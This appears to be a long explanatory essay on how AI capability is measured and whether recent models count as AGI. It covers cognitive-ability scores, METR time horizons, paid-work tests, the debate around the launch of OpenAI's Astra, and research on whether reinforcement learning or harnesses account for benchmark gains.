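| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the gain was uneven. Ten of the 30 extra points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing because it could not take in images or sound. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed added no points.

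The tasks behind the low scores are mostly easy for people. Memory storage includes remembering a grocery list or the name of someone met yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One sample question is what Napoleon's key strategy was in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, such as working out which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another. It scored zero again on a card-sorting task in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

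These totals depend on the combining rule, just as the invented ones did. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the same ten scores. The geometric mean, a simple alternative, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root of the product, so a single zero makes the total zero. By that rule, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, and the total doesn't reflect the two years of progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile for this reason.

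*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sorts eight of the ten abilities into two groups psychologists use for people. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence is the ability to handle new problems. If knowledge, literacy, mathematics and the two kinds of long-term memory count as crystallised, GPT-4 earned 44 per cent of the available points and GPT-5 earned 66 per cent. For the fluid abilities (reasoning, working memory and speed), the share rose from 17 to 47 per cent. The fluid share started lower and grew faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models have only memorised more.

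These scores do not cover newer models. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and the paper on coevolution, published in November, still used the 2025 figures. To produce a new total, someone would have to go through the tasks again, because people apply the framework's specifications by hand. Different graders may also disagree.

The table shows which advances could raise the total score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so its successors would not score higher by proving the Riemann hypothesis or solving the other unsolved Millennium problems. Of the 43 missing points, ten are for storing memories, which an AI could start to earn by remembering last week's conversations. Another seven are for speed, and six each are for retrieving memories, working memory and vision.

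A score of 100 would mean AGI by this definition and be strong evidence of it by most others. It would provide almost no evidence about superintelligence, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. The framework also leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. In October 2025, they thought a full score was unlikely within a year.

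### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests, including the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose percentile profiles that would provide these comparisons. Each ability would have an error margin, because a system can answer the same question differently each time and a test meant to isolate reasoning may partly measure something else.

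The profiles they have published are of hypothetical systems, and they consider current benchmarks inadequate for profiling a real one. The largest gaps are in tests of learning, attention, metacognition, social cognition and executive functions such as planning. In March 2026, Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle therefore launched a contest that offered $200,000 for new tests of those five abilities. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes how one pair of entrants won the prize for executive functions. Even with good tests of each ability, producing a profile also requires a representative sample of adults to take all of them.

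A system above the human median on all ten abilities would meet the definition of AGI that Genewein and colleagues use. Even ranking first on every ability wouldn't show that it was a superintelligence, because percentiles don't measure how far it outperforms people. The method also leaves out some things that matter to an employer, including how a system tends to behave without instructions. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and want separate tests of whole workflows.

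### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It collects tasks that people do on computers, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, because models fail more often as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

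$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where:

- $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. When $t = h$, the fraction is one half.
- $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's January 2026 table lists 50 per cent time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

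METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, since few of them are that long. "At least 16 hours" therefore means that the model reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure, and it could be much better than that. It reached this limit months before OpenAI launched Astra.

A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace a person for 12 hours. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is several times shorter. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, so 12 hours becomes three. The same curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of about seven minutes, though this shouldn't be taken literally because the formula may not hold so far from the middle of the data. But it explains how the same model can finish a 12-hour programming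 task and still be a poor choice for unsupervised work where every mistake has serious consequences.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how easily someone can check its results. A model that writes a correct program half the time can try again after each failure if a computer can test the program automatically. The same success rate would be useless for designing a bridge if the only way to check the design were to build it.

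METR reserves the word AGI for systems that can also do projects lasting months. Two months of work is about 330 hours, roughly 20 times the longest task that METR can now measure reliably. A high score on a longer set of tasks would be good evidence of persistence, planning and the ability to recover from mistakes, all of which AGI needs. But the tasks would cover a narrow range of work, so the score could not show that the system understands a film or handles an upset customer. It would not show superintelligence either, because people can do the tasks, and a model could have a very long time horizon without ever producing better work than a good engineer.

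### Tests of paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so tests that use such work bear most directly on the company's own claim. OpenAI built one called GDPval. According to VentureBeat, it covers 44 occupations in nine industries and uses products that professionals make, such as documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets. In the original 2025 version, experienced professionals compared a model's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's on just under half of the tasks.

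Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the same tasks differently. Its version, GDPval-AA, gives each model web access and a way to run commands, then compares the models' work in blind pairs. It converts the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. A player rated $d$ points higher should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2 led an early version of the ranking with a rating of 1442. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1785. If the scale stayed the same, the 343-point gap means judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work to GPT-5.2's about 88 per cent of the time.

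That is a large improvement, but it can't show how close either model is to AGI, because the ratings compare models only with one another. A model could win every comparison against its predecessors and still produce spreadsheets that no client would accept, or it could already be better than every professional. Although its numbers are older, the original version is better evidence about the threshold because it includes a human comparison.

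The Remote Labor Index is a harder test that uses whole projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, video animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

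The two tests gave very different results in the same autumn partly because they cover different amounts of a job. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and usually requires a single document. A freelance project may involve large files, unusual software and many parts that have to fit together, so one serious mistake can make all the work worthless. Neither result describes the systems of late 2026, which are several generations newer. Still, the gap between the tests is a reason not to assume that a system that can do half of professional tasks can do half of professional jobs.

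If a system did nearly all such projects as well as the freelancers, with few failures, it would nearly meet the Charter's definition, except for physical work. It might still not be AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because it might rely on an elaborate substitute for memory. Evidence of superintelligence would have to come from how much better, faster or more original its work was. Judges who decide only whether a client would accept a piece of work don't record how far it exceeds that standard.

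### The claim that language models were already AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the models of the time qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to tasks of any kind, because predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world.

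One objection is that language does not work this way in people. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. This is plausible, but it does not show that models can succeed at the open-ended range of tasks they can be asked to do. GPT-4 would attempt almost anything a user could put into words, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for reasoning about new problems.

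Bach replies that an intelligent system would learn far more from far less, and he objects to the vast computing power that present systems use for even simple queries. Both points concern efficiency, which may be a good sign of intelligence. But the definitions in use mostly concern what a system can do, so a machine that matched people at everything would meet them even if it were inefficient.

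In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego defended a similar claim in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that people hold AI to standards that no person meets. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, expertise in every field or a humanlike way of thinking, and that today's language models have enough breadth and depth to qualify.

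They are right that no individual is an expert in everything, and a definition of AGI that requires such expertise has drifted towards superintelligence. But many failures in the table above involve things ordinary people can do, such as remembering what happened yesterday. Bostrom, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes, compares current AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A person with severe amnesia is still intelligent but couldn't do most jobs, so whether lacking this kind of memory rules out AGI depends on whether AGI means having the right kind of intelligence or being able to do what people do.

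### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's claim for Astra was less definite than the headlines. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. The launch posts gave benchmark results instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

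Brockman's own argument rested on computer use, which he told Fortune (2026) could mark the start of the AGI era. He said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single moment he once expected. A system that can operate any program can attempt most office work without a special connection to each program. The examples in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* include filling in forms, updating customer records and laying out circuit boards.

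The demonstrations are relevant evidence of breadth, but because the seller chose them, they don't show how often the system fails or how it compares with an office worker. TechRepublic also noted that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. A company that defines AGI by economic work and announces that AGI has arrived has an obvious reason to publish that result. The omission doesn't prove that the score was bad, but it leaves the claim without its most relevant support.

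On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, went further and posted that AGI had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) connects the statement to Astra, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia's chips. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is right about that post, but Huang had used an easily met definition earlier in the year: an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

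Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with Huang's conclusion but gives its criteria, which it published in August 2025. It credits Astra with building its own software tools, learning during a session and, marginally, collaborating. It classes Astra as "competent AGI", the first of four stages. But Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains, while its first stage covers work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system at that stage could be very useful without being general.

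Forrester also concedes that what Astra learns disappears when the session ends. If so, Astra fails the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, however well it does elsewhere, because it can't get full marks for storing memories. Forrester accuses Marcus, who co-wrote that definition, of moving the threshold towards superintelligence, since some of the ten requirements in a bet Marcus made go well beyond that threshold. That may be a fair criticism of the bet, but it doesn't apply to the definition's memory requirement, because people can ordinarily remember a lesson from the day before.

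Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for AGI. Johnson, another expert in the article, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, on the grounds that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. This goes too far. People disagree about definitions, but anyone can pick one and check whether a system meets it, and for some definitions the answer is fairly clear.

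Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark counts against calling Astra a superintelligence but not against calling it AGI, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would easily pass as AGI. The lack of creativity, if real, does count against calling it AGI, but someone would have to specify what counts as a creative result before a test could confirm that lack.

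### Which disagreements are about facts

A simple way to sort these disputes is to ask which would end and which would continue if both sides had a complete record of how Astra performs on every task, including its failures.

| Dispute | After seeing the full record |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach on whether early language models were general | Still disagree, because they require different things of a general system |
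| Forrester and Marcus on whether "competent" is enough | Still disagree about the threshold |
| Huang and Marcus on whether AGI has arrived | Can't be settled until Huang states a definition |
| Whether Astra does most office work as well as the people who do it now | Settled by the record |
| Goertzel on Astra's lack of creativity | Settled only if they first agree on what counts as creative |

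Earlier in 2026, Brockman made a factual claim about AGI. According to R&D World, he put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there and predicted that AGI would still be jagged, but with a minimum level of competence that covered almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. This claim is about the system's weakest tasks, so confirming it takes more than a list of the best results. A random sample of computer work could confirm it, if ordinary workers did the same tasks and the failures were published along with the successes.

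There is much less evidence for superintelligence. Astra's supporters point to superhuman results in particular fields, but the definitions require them in nearly all fields. Even Huang didn't think the agents he was calling AGI in early 2026 could together match an organisation, and he put the odds that 100,000 of them could build Nvidia at zero.

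## Separating gains in the model from training refinements and tools

Someone can accept all of Astra's scores and still doubt that they show much progress towards AGI. A score can rise because the model has more ability, but also because its developers trained it to use its ability better, let it reason for longer or wrote better software around it. Some sceptics think recent progress has come mostly from such refinements, and that a large jump in fundamental capability would look different.

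The argument for this view is that pretraining gives a model a lot of ability, much of which the model uses badly. Each refinement helps the model use more of that ability, so scores can rise quickly for several years. But refinements can't add to that ability, so progress will slow once the model uses most of it, perhaps well short of AGI. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz calls making better use of existing AI "unhobbling". He thinks much of this work remains, although he also expects the models themselves to keep improving.

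Some experiments support the idea that base models have unused ability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how base models select an answer. A base model gives every possible answer $x$ a probability $p(x)$. Their method, power sampling, favours likely answers by selecting them in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Without further training, the base models did about as well on a single attempt as models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which presents a version more than ten times faster, takes this as strong support for the hypothesis that abilities credited to reinforcement learning are "largely latent within the base model".

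The view needs a definition of "fundamental" that someone can check. Otherwise a sceptic can call any advance a refinement after it has happened, and an enthusiast can call it a breakthrough. Four tests help:

- Keep the model the same and change its harness, to see how much of the score depends on the harness.
- Give the base model many attempts at a problem, to see whether later training taught it something new or made it more reliable.
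- Work out how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain.
- Look for a break in the long-run trend.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, which makes the benchmark well suited to testing the effect of a harness. Its score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and discards the model's reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness keeps the model's past moves and the short notes it wrote available to it. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

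The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and also uses compaction, which means that it condenses a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The two harnesses therefore differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on games that it keeps semi-private:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
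| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also 3.66 times as fast and used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More computation therefore can't explain the higher score. Astra could already solve nearly all the games, but the Standard harness hid much of that ability by making the model forget.

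So far this supports the sceptics, but scores also differ when the harness stays the same and only the model changes. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Better memory software can't explain these differences, because all four models had the same poor memory.

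After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW, which had also published this comparison, later explained that the scores came from different harnesses. Of the 92-point difference, about 55 points separate Sol from Astra with the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

Even this split is partly arbitrary, because a better model may gain more from a better harness. In July 2026 OpenAI tried retained reasoning and compaction on Sol, and Sol's score on the public games rose 25 points, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Astra gained 37 points on the semi-private games. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the harness would account for fewer points if it were changed before the model rather than after.

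A claim by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, would help the sceptics more if it held up. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with its software, compared with the official 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a team can tune a harness to the public games. If independent testers got the same result on unseen games, it would show that a model well behind Astra on the Standard harness also had nearly all the ability that ARC-AGI-3 requires. The test would also no longer be useful for ranking models with good harnesses, since they would all score close to 100 per cent.

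With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set this baseline by having about 500 members of the public play the games and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra's success therefore didn't come from more trial and error, since a harness that only allowed that would have made it use more actions than people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

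Changing the harness can't show where in training a model got its ability. Astra may be better than Sol because of pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Separating their effects requires examining the base model.

### Many attempts by the base model

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails each time with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. Its chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

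$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt looks incapable if it tries once, but in 100 attempts it has an 87 per cent chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of succeeding at least once. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 80 per cent per attempt, users will see a large improvement, even though the base model could already find the answer.

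*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The tests covered open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, as well as programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version.

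A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in one mathematics test. The base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it might have produced them without the extra training.

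Training can improve a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on one attempt. Its average success rate is 5 per cent, and it will almost certainly solve both if it gets 256 attempts at each. If training raises one chance to 60 per cent and lowers the other to zero, the average rises to 30 per cent, but the model can now solve only one of the problems.

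Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce, but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve. They don't claim this of every possible kind of reinforcement learning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, does expand that range.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability

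Liu and colleagues' ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was an early challenge to this conclusion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the project as finding that models reach new kinds of solutions if training goes on long enough. Yao and colleagues suggest that training at first mostly strengthens good choices the model already makes often. Once those choices are close to certain, their probability can't rise much further, and a better but rarer choice can become more likely when the model happens to try it. Training that stops early would then narrow the range of solutions a model reaches, while longer training could widen it.

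Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. Developers usually let a model try each training problem about eight times per round. If it succeeds once, its estimated success rate is one in eight, high enough that it would almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems. In their training run, single-attempt scores on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

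The researchers then followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that training produced gains as well as losses, which the total doesn't show, though 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

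The improved method, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, had its largest effect on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a difficult school mathematics competition. Pass@256 rose there from 53.3 per cent for the base model to 63.3 per cent, but changed by less than half a point on the other three benchmarks. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems, so it is weak evidence that the method greatly expands the range of problems a model can solve.

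Common training methods compare each attempt at a problem with the average of its group. If a model fails every attempt, they all score zero and it learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving the model worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond its limit, then continuing with reinforcement learning. They chose about 20 such problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that models can learn new things by distillation.

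*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides a cleaner case. It tested a model that takes in images as well as text on mazes. The base model never solved a maze with two or more turns in 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10 per cent of the two-turn mazes. If the base model had even a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 512 less than 1 per cent of the time. The improvement is therefore hard to explain as better use of an existing ability, at least for this simple task.

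Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why the results conflict. Nobody outside the company knows what was in a commercial model's pretraining data, so they trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were slightly too hard for the base model, raised pass@128 on the harder problems by up to 42 per cent.

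They also found a limit that supports the sceptics. When a type of story problem made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to solve it. When simple examples made up 1 per cent, reinforcement learning could, and the skill carried over to much harder problems. In these experiments, reinforcement learning built new abilities, but only from skills the model had learned in pretraining.

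There is less support for the claim that clever sampling can replace reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on a 4-billion-parameter base model. On MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, it raised the score from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4 per cent. On AIME problems, it did no better than choosing the most likely next token at every step. This was partly because more of its answers ran on without reaching a conclusion, so a higher length limit might help. Still, power sampling didn't match reinforcement learning on hard problems, which matter most to the sceptics' argument.

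The same experiment shows how small the trained model's contribution can look. The researchers let the base model write, but used the trained model's top-ranked next token whenever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of reinforcement learning's improvement on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone recovered 35 per cent. But when they used the base model's top-ranked token wherever the models disagreed, most of the remaining gain disappeared. The base model had nearly all the skills needed to write a solution, but could not reliably make a small share of the decisions, roughly 250 in an answer of average length.

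These studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, but can also extend the range of problems it can solve when the practice problems are slightly too hard for it. The sceptical view is right about much of what happens in training, but wrong if it treats the base model's abilities as a fixed limit. All this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and from training runs that universities and companies were able to publish. The laboratories keep the base models of their best systems private, so outsiders can't run the same test on Astra.

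### Converting refinements into training compute

Even if a refinement adds no new ability, it may be worth as much as a far larger model. Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to compare the two in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They asked how many times more training compute a model would need to get the same gain without the refinement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. If $S(C)$ is the score of a plain model with training compute $C$, and $S'(C)$ is its score with the refinement, the compute-equivalent gain is the number $g$ for which

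$$S(gC) = S'(C)$$

How much progress a score increase represents depends on how quickly ordinary scaling raises that score. Suppose a plain model gains 5 points on a benchmark for every tenfold increase in training compute. A harness that adds 10 points then raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds 20 points, a harness that adds the same 10 points matches only about a threefold increase.

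Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results on tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and specially generated training data. Most improved performance more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using twenty times would have. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run. These figures describe 2023 models and are now mainly of historical interest.

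More recent estimates cover overall improvements in methods, including better pretraining, so they don't isolate the gains from harnesses or reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues give a long-run rate of threefold a year and cite newer work that estimates about sixfold for modern models. They multiply the threefold rate by a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware and a 2.5-fold yearly increase in spending to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They stress that every factor is uncertain, so the total could be considerably higher or lower.

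If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a refinement worth a fivefold increase equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and one worth a twentyfold increase equals about 16 months. Either could put a company ahead of its competitors, but a few years of steady progress would produce gains at least as large anyway.

The method requires knowing how the plain model's performance improves with training compute. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train Sol and Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how much larger Sol would have to be to gain 55 points on ARC-AGI-3. The answer also varies by task, since a calculator can replace a great deal of training compute in long multiplication but doesn't help with poetry.

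The most interesting gains are those that no amount of extra compute seems able to provide. Long-term memory may be one, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 had. If a new method gave a model long-term memory, scaling the old method might never match it. By this standard, a change of a few lines of code could be fundamental, and a very expensive training run could count as a refinement.

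### Breaks in the trend

A jump in fundamental capability should also show up as a break in the rate of progress. Such a break is hard to see on individual benchmarks because each covers only a limited range of difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a statistical model to estimate each AI system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The scale can extend beyond any single test because it includes easy benchmarks that distinguish between weak systems and hard ones that distinguish between strong systems. Genewein and colleagues consider this technique, known as benchmark stitching, a sound basis for extrapolating trends.

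GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

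Progress therefore sped up in 2024 and has stayed at about the new rate since. At 14 to 15 points a year, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to 165 or 166 by Astra's launch, so Astra's 167 is only slightly above the trend that began in 2024.

The 2024 speed-up is a problem for both sides. It came at about the time laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, with o1 the first well-known example. If this training was the cause, the clearest break in the index came from a refinement rather than a larger base model, though the timing doesn't prove this because spending and data also changed. But if the refinement only drew on ability the models already had, the gains should run out after a while, and two years later the index shows no sign of that. Sceptics can reply that the models had a great deal of unused ability. They would then have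 to say how much, because enough to sustain this rate for many years might also be enough to reach AGI.

ARC Prize nevertheless describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change", and its Greg Kamradt speaks of a "meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the launch. The rise from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness looks like one, but it looks less abrupt when measured in odds, which are the score divided by the shortfall from 100 per cent. The odds are about 1 to 250 for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4 per cent, 1 to 12 for Sol, and 1.7 to 1 for Astra. They improved about 21-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about 20-fold from Sol to Astra.

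Few people saw a breakthrough when the score rose from 0.4 to 7.8 per cent, but measured in odds it was just as large a step. Odds are only a rough guide because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency, not just the share of games solved. But scores on many tests follow this pattern. They stay near zero while a model improves, rise sharply as its ability passes the difficulty of the test, then flatten near 100 per cent.

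### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. If language models regularly gain abilities this way, the next model might cross a threshold without warning.

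Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability $q$, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$:

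| Correct digits | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each digit of an answer can improve steadily while its score on whole answers stays close to zero and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the sudden jumps largely turned into smooth curves.

This is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside the model from a sudden change in a score. The change in score can still matter in practice. A bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to it. Partial credit also makes a jump easier to predict only if someone thought to measure the right partial skill beforehand. A jump on one all-or-nothing benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a change in fundamental capability.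 A lasting change of pace across many benchmarks, like the one in 2024, is much stronger evidence.

### Do small gains add up to a large one?

These calculations also support an objection to the distinction itself. If enough refinements add up to a large improvement, it may not matter whether any one of them was fundamental. Many small changes drive algorithmic efficiency, and at threefold a year they would increase it by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

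*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how small gains could produce what looks like a new ability. If a task has five independent steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, it completes the task with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.2 per cent. If training little more than doubles the success rate on each step, to 70 per cent, the model completes the task with probability $0.7^5$, or 17 per cent, which is about 70 times as often.

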